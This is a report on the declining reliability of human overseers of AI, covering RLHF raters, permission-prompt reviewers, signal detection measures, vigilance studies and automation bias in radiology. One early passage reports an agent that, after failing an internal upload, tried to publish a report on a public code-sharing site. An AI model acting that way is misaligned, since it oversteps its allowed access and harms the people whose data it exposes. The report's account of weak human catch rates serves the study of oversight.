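# Declining reliability of human overseers in long AI deployments

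## What overseers do and how their accuracy is measured

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when their professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The paper judges the success of oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

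In this report, an overseer is any person whose judgement is used to check or steer an AI system. Overseers include reviewers, who approve or reject a system's actions or outputs while it is in use, and raters, whose labels or preferences developers use to train or evaluate a system. Oversight works only if these people can tell faulty output from sound output for as long as the system is in use. Their accuracy can fall over hours, months or years, and the reasons differ for each timescale.

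### A reviewer approving commands

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In Manual mode, it stops and shows the developer a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

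The command runs only if the developer chooses Yes. If the developer adds a comment when choosing No, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working. In the main conversation, a No without a comment ends the agent's turn. The developer can also choose "don't ask again", which saves a rule that can approve every later command of the same form in that project. Harmless commands, such as listing the files in a directory, run without a prompt.

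The overseer approves or blocks a single action. Blocking a safe action wastes a little time, but approving a harmful one may do irreversible damage. For instance, the command `git reset --hard` can discard work that the developer has not yet committed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

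Under Anthropic's *permission modes*, interactive sessions now start in auto mode instead of Manual mode, and a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. Some users and organisations still use Manual mode. In auto mode, the software goes back to asking the developer when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Passing a decision from an automated system to a person in this way is called deferral. Anthropic also still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

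### A rater comparing answers

Raters provide the judgements used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from those judgements. Lambert (2025) describes the basic pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Raters then read a prompt with two or more answers and mark which they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

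Fitting needs some assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When answers A and B have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either one. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

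Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' recorded choices. It does this by reducing the average of a loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), computed for each comparison. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the order the rater gave, whether or not the rater was right.

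The last step is optimisation. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so as to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The second term is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Without it, the language model tends to find answers that score well but are not good. Lambert describes a common pattern in which, even with the penalty, the reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines.

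A rater's mistake shifts a reward function, which then scores answers no person will read, but the mistake doesn't directly block an answer or let one through. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this way of learning a reward function from human feedback to deep learning. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

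Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. The predicted probability of choosing a vastly better clip therefore levels off at 95%. The 10% stays the same from the first comparison to the last, although a contractor might compare several thousand pairs for one task.

AI systems have since taken over much of this labelling. Lambert estimates that one preference label costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model, but finds that AI data has not completely replaced human data. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and that AI labels are the reverse. The rule will remain true of human labels only if raters' errors don't become systematic.

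### Catch rate, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Take the reviewer first. Every request is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either rejects it or lets it pass. Two proportions describe the results:

- the catch rate is the share of faulty items that the overseer rejects
- the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly rejects.

Measuring an overseer's accuracy requires both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so a test that scores only catches "rewards suspicion" (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

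Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses, combines the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory assumes that each item gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. This amount varies from item to item and is higher on average for faulty items than for sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer rejects any item for which the evidence exceeds a threshold.

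Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread that both groups share. It measures how well the overseer can tell faulty from sound. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and so measures how much evidence of a fault the overseer demands before rejecting. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, both come straight from the two rates:

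d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas can be derived by setting the average for sound items at 0, the average for faulty items at d′ and the threshold at k. Then z(false-alarm rate) = −k and z(catch rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing its sign gives c = k − d′/2, which is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards accepting items, and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejecting them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same convention when it applies the theory to language models acting as overseers.

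For example, a developer reviews 1,000 commands, of which 50 are faulty, and rejects 40 of the faulty commands and 95 of the 950 sound ones. The catch rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10. From a table of the normal curve, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. This reviewer discriminates fairly well and leans slightly towards approval.

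Suppose the catch rate later drops to 0.60. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the catch rate alone cannot show whether the developer has become worse at seeing faults or sees them as well as before but demands more evidence before saying No. The false-alarm rate distinguishes the two cases.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
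| Later, if only the criterion has risen | 60% | 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 |
| Later, if only sensitivity has fallen | 60% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.22 |

Of 950 commands with no faults, the developer would now reject about 29 in one case and about 232 in the other. The remedies also differ, because instructions or incentives may move the developer's threshold for rejecting a command but will not restore the ability to spot faults.

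If false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, and Skinner and Giesbrecht note that a rising criterion then can't be distinguished from falling sensitivity. With few faulty items, an observed rate of exactly 0 or 1 is common, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual correction, which is to add one half to each count, so a reviewer who catches all 5 of 5 faulty items gets a catch rate of 5.5/6, or 0.92. d′ also depends on both the person and the set of items. Someone who always spots a command that deletes a directory may miss a subtle leak of credentials every time.

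A rater chooses between two answers instead of deciding whether to reject one. Rater accuracy is measured by the flip rate, η, which is the probability that a label is the opposite of the correct one. Both answers may be good or both bad, so the correct label is the preference that a careful reading under the labelling instructions would give. For a rater with no bias towards either side, signal detection theory gives z(1 − η) = d′/√2, where d′ is the rater's sensitivity to the better answer. A rater with a d′ of 2.12 flips about 7% of labels, and one with a d′ of 0.95 flips 25%.

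### Why an approval rate is not a measure of reliability

Companies can easily count approvals, but to measure a catch rate, someone has to know which items were faulty. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks the high rate suggests that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but it can't be determined from the approval rate alone.

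Imagine 10,000 requests, 300 of them faulty. One reviewer rejects exactly those 300. Another pays no attention and rejects 3% of everything at random, which on average stops 9 faulty requests and 291 sound ones, and lets 291 faulty ones run. Both approve 97%. The first has a catch rate of 100%, and the second has one of 3% and a d′ of zero. In general

rejection rate = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate,

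where p is the share of requests that are faulty. That is one equation with three unknowns.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative, though it is open to the same objection. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are clearly able to refuse. But plans may be inadequate far more often than single commands are, and users also ordinarily ask for changes to a plan by rejecting it.

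Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. If 3% of requests are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 97% of the time, while one who rejects 3% of requests at random is right about 94% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a related concern that people working with AI advice can perform equally well while using different thresholds for accepting evidence.

A high threshold for rejecting requests is not always a mistake, so a rise in the threshold does not always count as decline. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common faults are. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a d′ of 2.12 and 3% of requests are faulty. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best policy catches only 28% of faults and rejects almost no sound requests. If a miss is a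 hundred times as bad, the best policy catches 94% of faults and wrongly stops 30% of sound requests.

### Reliability as a function of time

An overseer's reliability at time t is the pair of rates at that time, or equivalently d′(t) and c(t). It declines when d′ falls, or when c moves away from the value that best balances the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms. A rater's reliability is measured by η(t), and a pool's by the average of η(t) over the raters labelling at time t.

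An overseer's accuracy can decline with time since the session began, the number of prompts they have seen, or the calendar date, and each kind of decline has a different cause.

| Timescale | What changes | Does rest restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Fatigue, including the vigilance decrement: detection of rare targets falls as time on a monitoring task grows | Largely, yes |
| Weeks to months | Habituation: the response to a prompt weakens because the person has met it many times | In part; some attention comes back after time away and fades again with use |
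| Months to years | Deskilling: a person who relies on a machine for a task loses the ability to do or judge it unaided | No; it takes unaided practice |
| Months to years | Changes in the pool: different people, or different standards, produce the labels | No; it takes retraining or recalibration, and no single rater need have got worse |

The table has no row for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, because a person can show it on the first decision.

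Short-term changes in reliability are the hardest to observe in ordinary work. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, 3% of them faulty, sees only three faulty ones. Collecting the 50 in the worked example would take more than three weeks of working days, and a catch rate of 80% would still have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. During that time, fatigue would have risen and fallen every day, and habituation may have set in. Measuring reliability hour by hour requires planted errors, which are known faulty items mixed in with the real ones. Their timing also matters, since tests held only on Monday mornings would miss most of the fatigue.

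## Fatigue within a session

An overseer's accuracy declines fastest within a single sitting. The best-studied form of this decline is the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more rare targets the longer they watch for them. Psychologists have mostly studied it in laboratories, and findings from the few studies of people at work only partly match those results.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), operators searching for submarines began to miss more of them after about 30 minutes on watch, and those searching for aircraft began to miss more after about 45 minutes.

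Mackworth (1948) built a laboratory task that copied the sweep of a radar display. For two hours, an observer watched a thin line move in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. Detection dropped steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Mackworth recommended watches of no more than 30 minutes.

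According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), he also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

A permission prompt stays on the screen until the developer answers, whereas a double jump on the clock is over in an instant and is missed by an observer who looks away. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a session when the signals stay visible, so Mackworth's curve may not apply to a reviewer who works at their own pace. The curve is also an average over many people. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow such a smooth curve, which is a reason for caution when building one into a simulation of a tiring overseer.

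### Does sensitivity fall or does the criterion rise?

Mackworth's counts of detections can't show whether observers' sensitivity (d′) fell or their criterion became stricter. Two experiments published in 1963 had conflicting results. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d′ held steady. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that d′ fell.

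Klein and Feltmate trace the argument from there. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured the criterion as the explanation for the decline. John Swets reviewed the field and found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline, and that d′ fell by about 20% in the experiments where it fell at all. Raja Parasuraman narrowed those cases to tasks with a fast stream of events in which the observer had to compare each event with a remembered standard. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71.

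Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss was an artefact of easy tasks. These tasks produce almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion looks like falling sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, a few of the other words named animals without four legs, which were easy to confuse with the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers analysed all the responses, but the fall disappeared when they compared only the targets with the confusable words. The stricter criterion remained in that comparison.

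Observers may also stop looking altogether for a while. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, who catches 80% of faulty commands and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, starts approving a quarter of all prompts unread. Both rates drop by a quarter, to 60% and 7.5%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.69, down from 2.12, and a c of 0.59, up from 0.22. Sensitivity and criterion both seem to have changed, although the developer judges the prompts they do read as before.

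McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal to distinguish lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses. People miss even very strong signals during a lapse, so misses of obvious targets indicate how often they lapse. The study found all three changes late in the session. Other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset and found more lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that low false-alarm rates and lapses can each make sensitivity (d′) appear to decline when it hasn't, but that there are no grounds to rule out a real decline in every task. Current evidence supports the stricter criterion and the lapses better than the loss of sensitivity.

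### Why detection falls

Resource-depletion theory, the oldest of the leading theories, holds that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up attention faster than the observer can replace it. Mindlessness theory starts from the opposite premise, that the task is too dull. As *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) explains this theory, repetition makes the common response automatic, and the observer then needs more and more control to override it when a rare target appears. The closely related mind-wandering account adds that attention drifts to the observer's own thoughts.

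Resource-control theory combines the two. It holds that the supply of attention stays constant over a session, but executive control, the ability to keep a goal in view and suppress distractions, weakens. The mind wanders by default, and people need that control to prevent it. The mechanisms imply different remedies.

| Account | Breaks | A harder task | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Rest refills the supply, so longer breaks should help more | Steeper decline | Little help once the supply is low |
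| Mindlessness and mind-wandering | Any interruption helps, even a short one | Smaller decline, if the difficulty makes the task less monotonous | Helps if it keeps the person engaged |
| Resource control | Help if they restore control | Steeper decline, because less attention is spare | Helps if it sustains control |

The depletion account does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since a call gives an observer little rest. In another clock experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline. The evidence on motivation is mixed. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, cite one experiment in which an unexpected cash reward after an hour restored part of the lost performance, and another in which the threat of a large loss for errors lessened the decline. If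 observers' mental resources had simply run out, money should not have helped, but the recovery was only partial.

Some experiments find that performance declines more steeply in demanding tasks, and others find the reverse. Hemmerich and colleagues report a study in which a medium load avoided the decline, though other studies have not always found this. Time pressure may explain some of the conflict. Gartenberg and colleagues had 57 students watch pairs of letters for 40 minutes, with some judging the pairs against a remembered rule and others comparing the two letters on the screen. Accuracy declined faster among those using the remembered rule only if the researchers counted slow answers as errors. A reviewer with no deadline may therefore become slower before becoming less accurate.

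Luna and colleagues tested resource-control theory with data from 617 people who did a 33-minute task measuring both vigilance and executive control. Both declined, and detection fell more in people whose executive control fell more. But the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, and detection also fell in people whose executive control did not decline, so loss of control can explain only a small part of the fall in detection. None of the theories is well enough established to base a reviewer's working hours on, although several experiments support short interruptions.

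### Rare faults are missed from the start

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. As that share rose, correct detections and false alarms both became more common, which suggests that people reported rows more readily when they expected more targets.

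Some of this is sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an overseer makes the fewest errors by rejecting an item only when it is more likely to be faulty than sound. Under the normal-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, an item at distance c from the midpoint is e^(d′c) times as likely to come from the faulty group as from the sound one. Multiplying by the odds of a fault, p/(1 − p), and setting the result equal to 1 gives the best criterion:

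c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, the best criterion is 0.27 when 36% of items are faulty and 1.84 when 2% are. Moving from the first criterion to the second lowers the catch rate from 79% to 22% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 0.2%, even if the reviewer loses no skill or energy. When misses are much worse than false alarms, the best criterion is far lower.

People also search less as a session goes on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model in which an observer looking for rare targets keeps the same d′ (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) but gives up on each item sooner and demands more evidence before reporting a target. They suggest that the same two changes happen during a session. A reviewer who has seen only safe commands for an hour has good reason to expect another safe one, so part of what looks like fatigue may be learning that faults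 are rare.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people review a coding agent's commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

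The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
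| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so the catch rates alone don't show how well either one distinguishes commands that should be blocked from those that shouldn't.

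Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The drop matters for long deployments, but fatigue can't explain why about five out of six dangerous commands got through even early in a session.

The drop may not be due to fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked through fastest, they might have caught little at any point. Anthropic does not give the size of either group, but if no group did better than 17%, the overall rate implies that the 5% group had at most about 300 testers and 15 catches.

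The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than developers at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss a difference as large as 13.6% against 89%.

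The study also can't separate fatigue from habituation. Time at work and the number of prompts answered rise together, so a tester at prompt 60 is both more tired and more used to saying yes. Some testers may also have got into the habit of approving prompts over months of using such agents before the study. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving some testers a rest before the dangerous command, or by spreading the same number of prompts over a longer session.

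The published figures also don't show whether the testers became worse at recognising danger. Anthropic doesn't give their false-alarm rate, but users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers' false-alarm rate was also 3% early in the session, when they caught 17% of dangerous commands, then d′ = z(0.17) − z(0.03) = −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93. If false alarms stayed at 3% while catches fell to 5%, d′ fell to −1.64 + 1.88 = 0.24, and the testers had little ability left to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If false alarms also fell, to 0.5%, then z(0.005) = −2.58 and d′ was still 0.93, so the testers could tell the commands apart as well as before but rejected fewer of both kinds.

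| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| After 50 prompts, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| After 50 prompts, if only the criterion has moved | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| After 50 prompts, if testers read fewer prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

In the last row, the testers judge the prompts they read as well as before but approve about 71% of prompts without reading them, which cuts both rates by that share. In the second row, c rises even though the testers' threshold has not moved, because c is measured from a midpoint that shifts when d′ falls.

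The testers' answers to ordinary prompts, where the command was safe, would help show which of the three explanations is right. Late in the session, testers would have rejected about 30 of every 1,000 safe commands under the first explanation, 5 under the second and 9 under the third. Anthropic could calculate the actual rate if the vendor kept those answers.

### Experts reading mammograms

A much larger test, in breast screening in England, studied trained people doing their real work. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres and 1,194,147 women. The readers worked through batches with a median of 35 women. In the control group, both readers took a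 batch in the same order. In the other group, one reader went forwards and the other backwards, so each started with the women the other read last. If readers detect fewer cancers as they tire, pairs reading in opposite orders should find more cancers than pairs reading in the same order.

Pairs of readers who read a batch in opposite orders did not find significantly more cancers than pairs who read it in the same order. They found cancer in 0.88% and 0.87% of women respectively, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Individual readers' recall rate fell during a batch, from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the fortieth, but their cancer detection rate stayed about the same. The trial had two weaknesses. Second readers at 30 of the 46 centres could see the first reader's decision, and a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read. However, the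 result was the same at the centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) used data from the same trial to follow readers for longer, through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers found within three years of a clear screening result, to estimate how many the readers had missed. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Detection did not fall significantly. In signal detection theory terms, d′ held steady and the criterion rose.

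The order of the women is unlikely to explain this pattern, because recall also fell for readers who took the same batches in reverse. Faster readers choosing longer sessions are also unlikely to explain it, because recall fell within every length of session. Neither check accounts for readers deciding for themselves when to stop, and those who stopped when they felt tired contributed few decisions made while tired.

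"No significant fall" is also consistent with a small one. The researchers estimate that every five additional cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. That compounds to about 4% fewer cancers detected over 100 cases and about 8% fewer over 200, with an interval for the latter from 21% fewer to 3% more. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women reported a statistically significant 5% fall in detection over the first 100 cases, along with a 19% fall in false alarms. Although the two studies reached different conclusions, both results are consistent with a modest loss but not with a drop like the one from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

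Readers recalled about 5% of women just after a night away from the screen and about 4.7% just after a break of 20 minutes or more, and each time the rate then gradually fell. Breaks brought more false alarms and no clear gain in cancers found, so the researchers recommend letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose. This contradicts the half-hour limit that Mackworth drew from his clock experiments. The recommendation probably suits only reviewers whose criterion for flagging a case starts low. These readers recalled women with minimal signs of cancer, so they could become stricter without missing many real cases.

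Screening readers differ from the testers in several ways that may protect them. They must read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year, and their centres audit the cancers they miss. Reading is also their whole task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a developer's other work. Pace may matter too, since Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which detection of simulated threats clearly declined only when the bags came quickly.

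### Time of day

In another study, radiologists raised more false alarms in the late morning and late afternoon, but their ability to find cancers did not differ significantly by time of day. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, compared test readings by 197 radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 in the morning and 71.70% between 10 and noon, so the false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. Specificity was back at 81.39% between 2 and 4 in the afternoon and fell to 73.95% between 4 and 6.

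This is weaker evidence than the British data. Each radiologist contributed only one reading, so the morning and midday figures come from different people, and the time of day is a poor guide to how long someone has been working. A third of the test cases were cancers, far more than in screening, and readers who know they are taking a test may behave differently. A lunch break or differences between the groups might explain the afternoon recovery.

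How much people tire may depend on their experience. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises a study of almost 100,000 screening examinations in Rhode Island. The study found no rise in recalls through the day among radiologists with more than five years of experience. Among those with five years or less who were reading three-dimensional mammograms, the odds of recall rose by 11.5% with every hour, which would nearly double them over six hours.

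In a well-known 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported an apparently much larger effect. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate recovered after a food break. Critics answered that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last. They also argued that judges may avoid starting a long case just before a break, which would lower the approval rate late in a session because favourable rulings take longer. The study also measured only approvals, which don't show whether the judges became less accurate.

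### Raters labelling training data

The closest evidence on raters comes from image labelling. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than a million answers from 94 people who labelled street scenes for training computer vision systems. The raters answered questions such as whether an object was a human being, taking an average of 0.9 seconds each. Each question was answered by several people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's or was "can't solve". About 4% of answers were errors by this definition.

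As raters worked continuously, their errors became less common at first and then more common. In the researchers' full model, which allows for differences between raters and between images, t hours of continuous work multiply the odds of an error by 0.542^t × 1.212^(t²). The odds are lowest after about 1.6 hours, return to their starting level after about 3.2 hours and reach nearly 1.9 times that level after four. The early improvement looks like warming up, and a test that stopped after an hour would have found no fatigue.

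The pattern did not hold in a second set of 175,962 answers from 18 people, where hours of work had no significant effect in the full model. Even in the first set, hours of work helped little in predicting errors, raising the model's AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction) by 0.009. Adding differences between raters to that model raised the AUC by a further 0.072, and adding differences between images instead raised it by 0.138. In this kind of work, the rater and the ambiguity of the image matter much more than the hours worked.

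## Automation bias and the loss of unaided skill

Rested, attentive people also approve faulty output, and when a machine has advised them, their errors tend to match the machine's. Automation bias is this tendency to follow the machine instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation.

Researchers can distinguish automation bias from fatigue by sorting an overseer's decisions according to whether the machine was right. If the machine is usually right, its advice may make the overseer more accurate overall but less likely to catch the machine's mistakes, which is the overseer's job. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability, takes longer to develop and produces a different pattern.

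| Cause | Machine right | Machine wrong | Machine off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More errors late in a session | More errors late in a session | More errors late in a session |
| Automation bias | Fewer errors than when working alone | More errors than when working alone | No change |
| Deskilling | Little change, because the machine covers the loss | More errors as the months pass | More errors as the months pass |

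### Omission, commission and complacency

An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. An error of commission is accepting incorrect output from the machine, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for more tests because the software marked her mammogram. A developer using a coding agent can make either error, by overlooking a harmful command because no warning appeared or by approving one because the agent described it as harmless.

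Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias affects the decision the person then makes. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, because both depend on how people allocate attention, and that experts are prone to both. A person can look carefully and still follow the machine, so records of what someone opened or looked at measure complacency better than they measure automation bias.

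### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that an AI system had suggested a grade for each one, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

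| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare these results with unaided reading. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway, so the experiment shows how closely accuracy followed the suggestions, but not how many errors they caused.

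Two smaller studies did have an unaided baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Following a false mark is an error of commission, and in this small sample AI did not increase such errors among the most experienced readers.

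In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found errors of omission among experienced breast-screening readers. Ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median catch rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations a second on these cases with AI and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain the missed cancers, although the fixation rate doesn't show whether a reader looked in the right place.

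On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the same readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it (61% compared with 79%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did when the AI showed three prompts. Commission errors would have increased false alarms. Perhaps the readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would reduce both cancers detected and false alarms. Because they all did the unaided round first, the design can't rule this out.

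Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may give little protection against automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports an experiment in Milan in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's grades by one category without telling the six radiologists. The radiologists followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before making their own reading, and moved towards it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it afterwards.

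People sometimes defer less to machines than to each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as they were if it came from a person.

### People correcting AI-made labels

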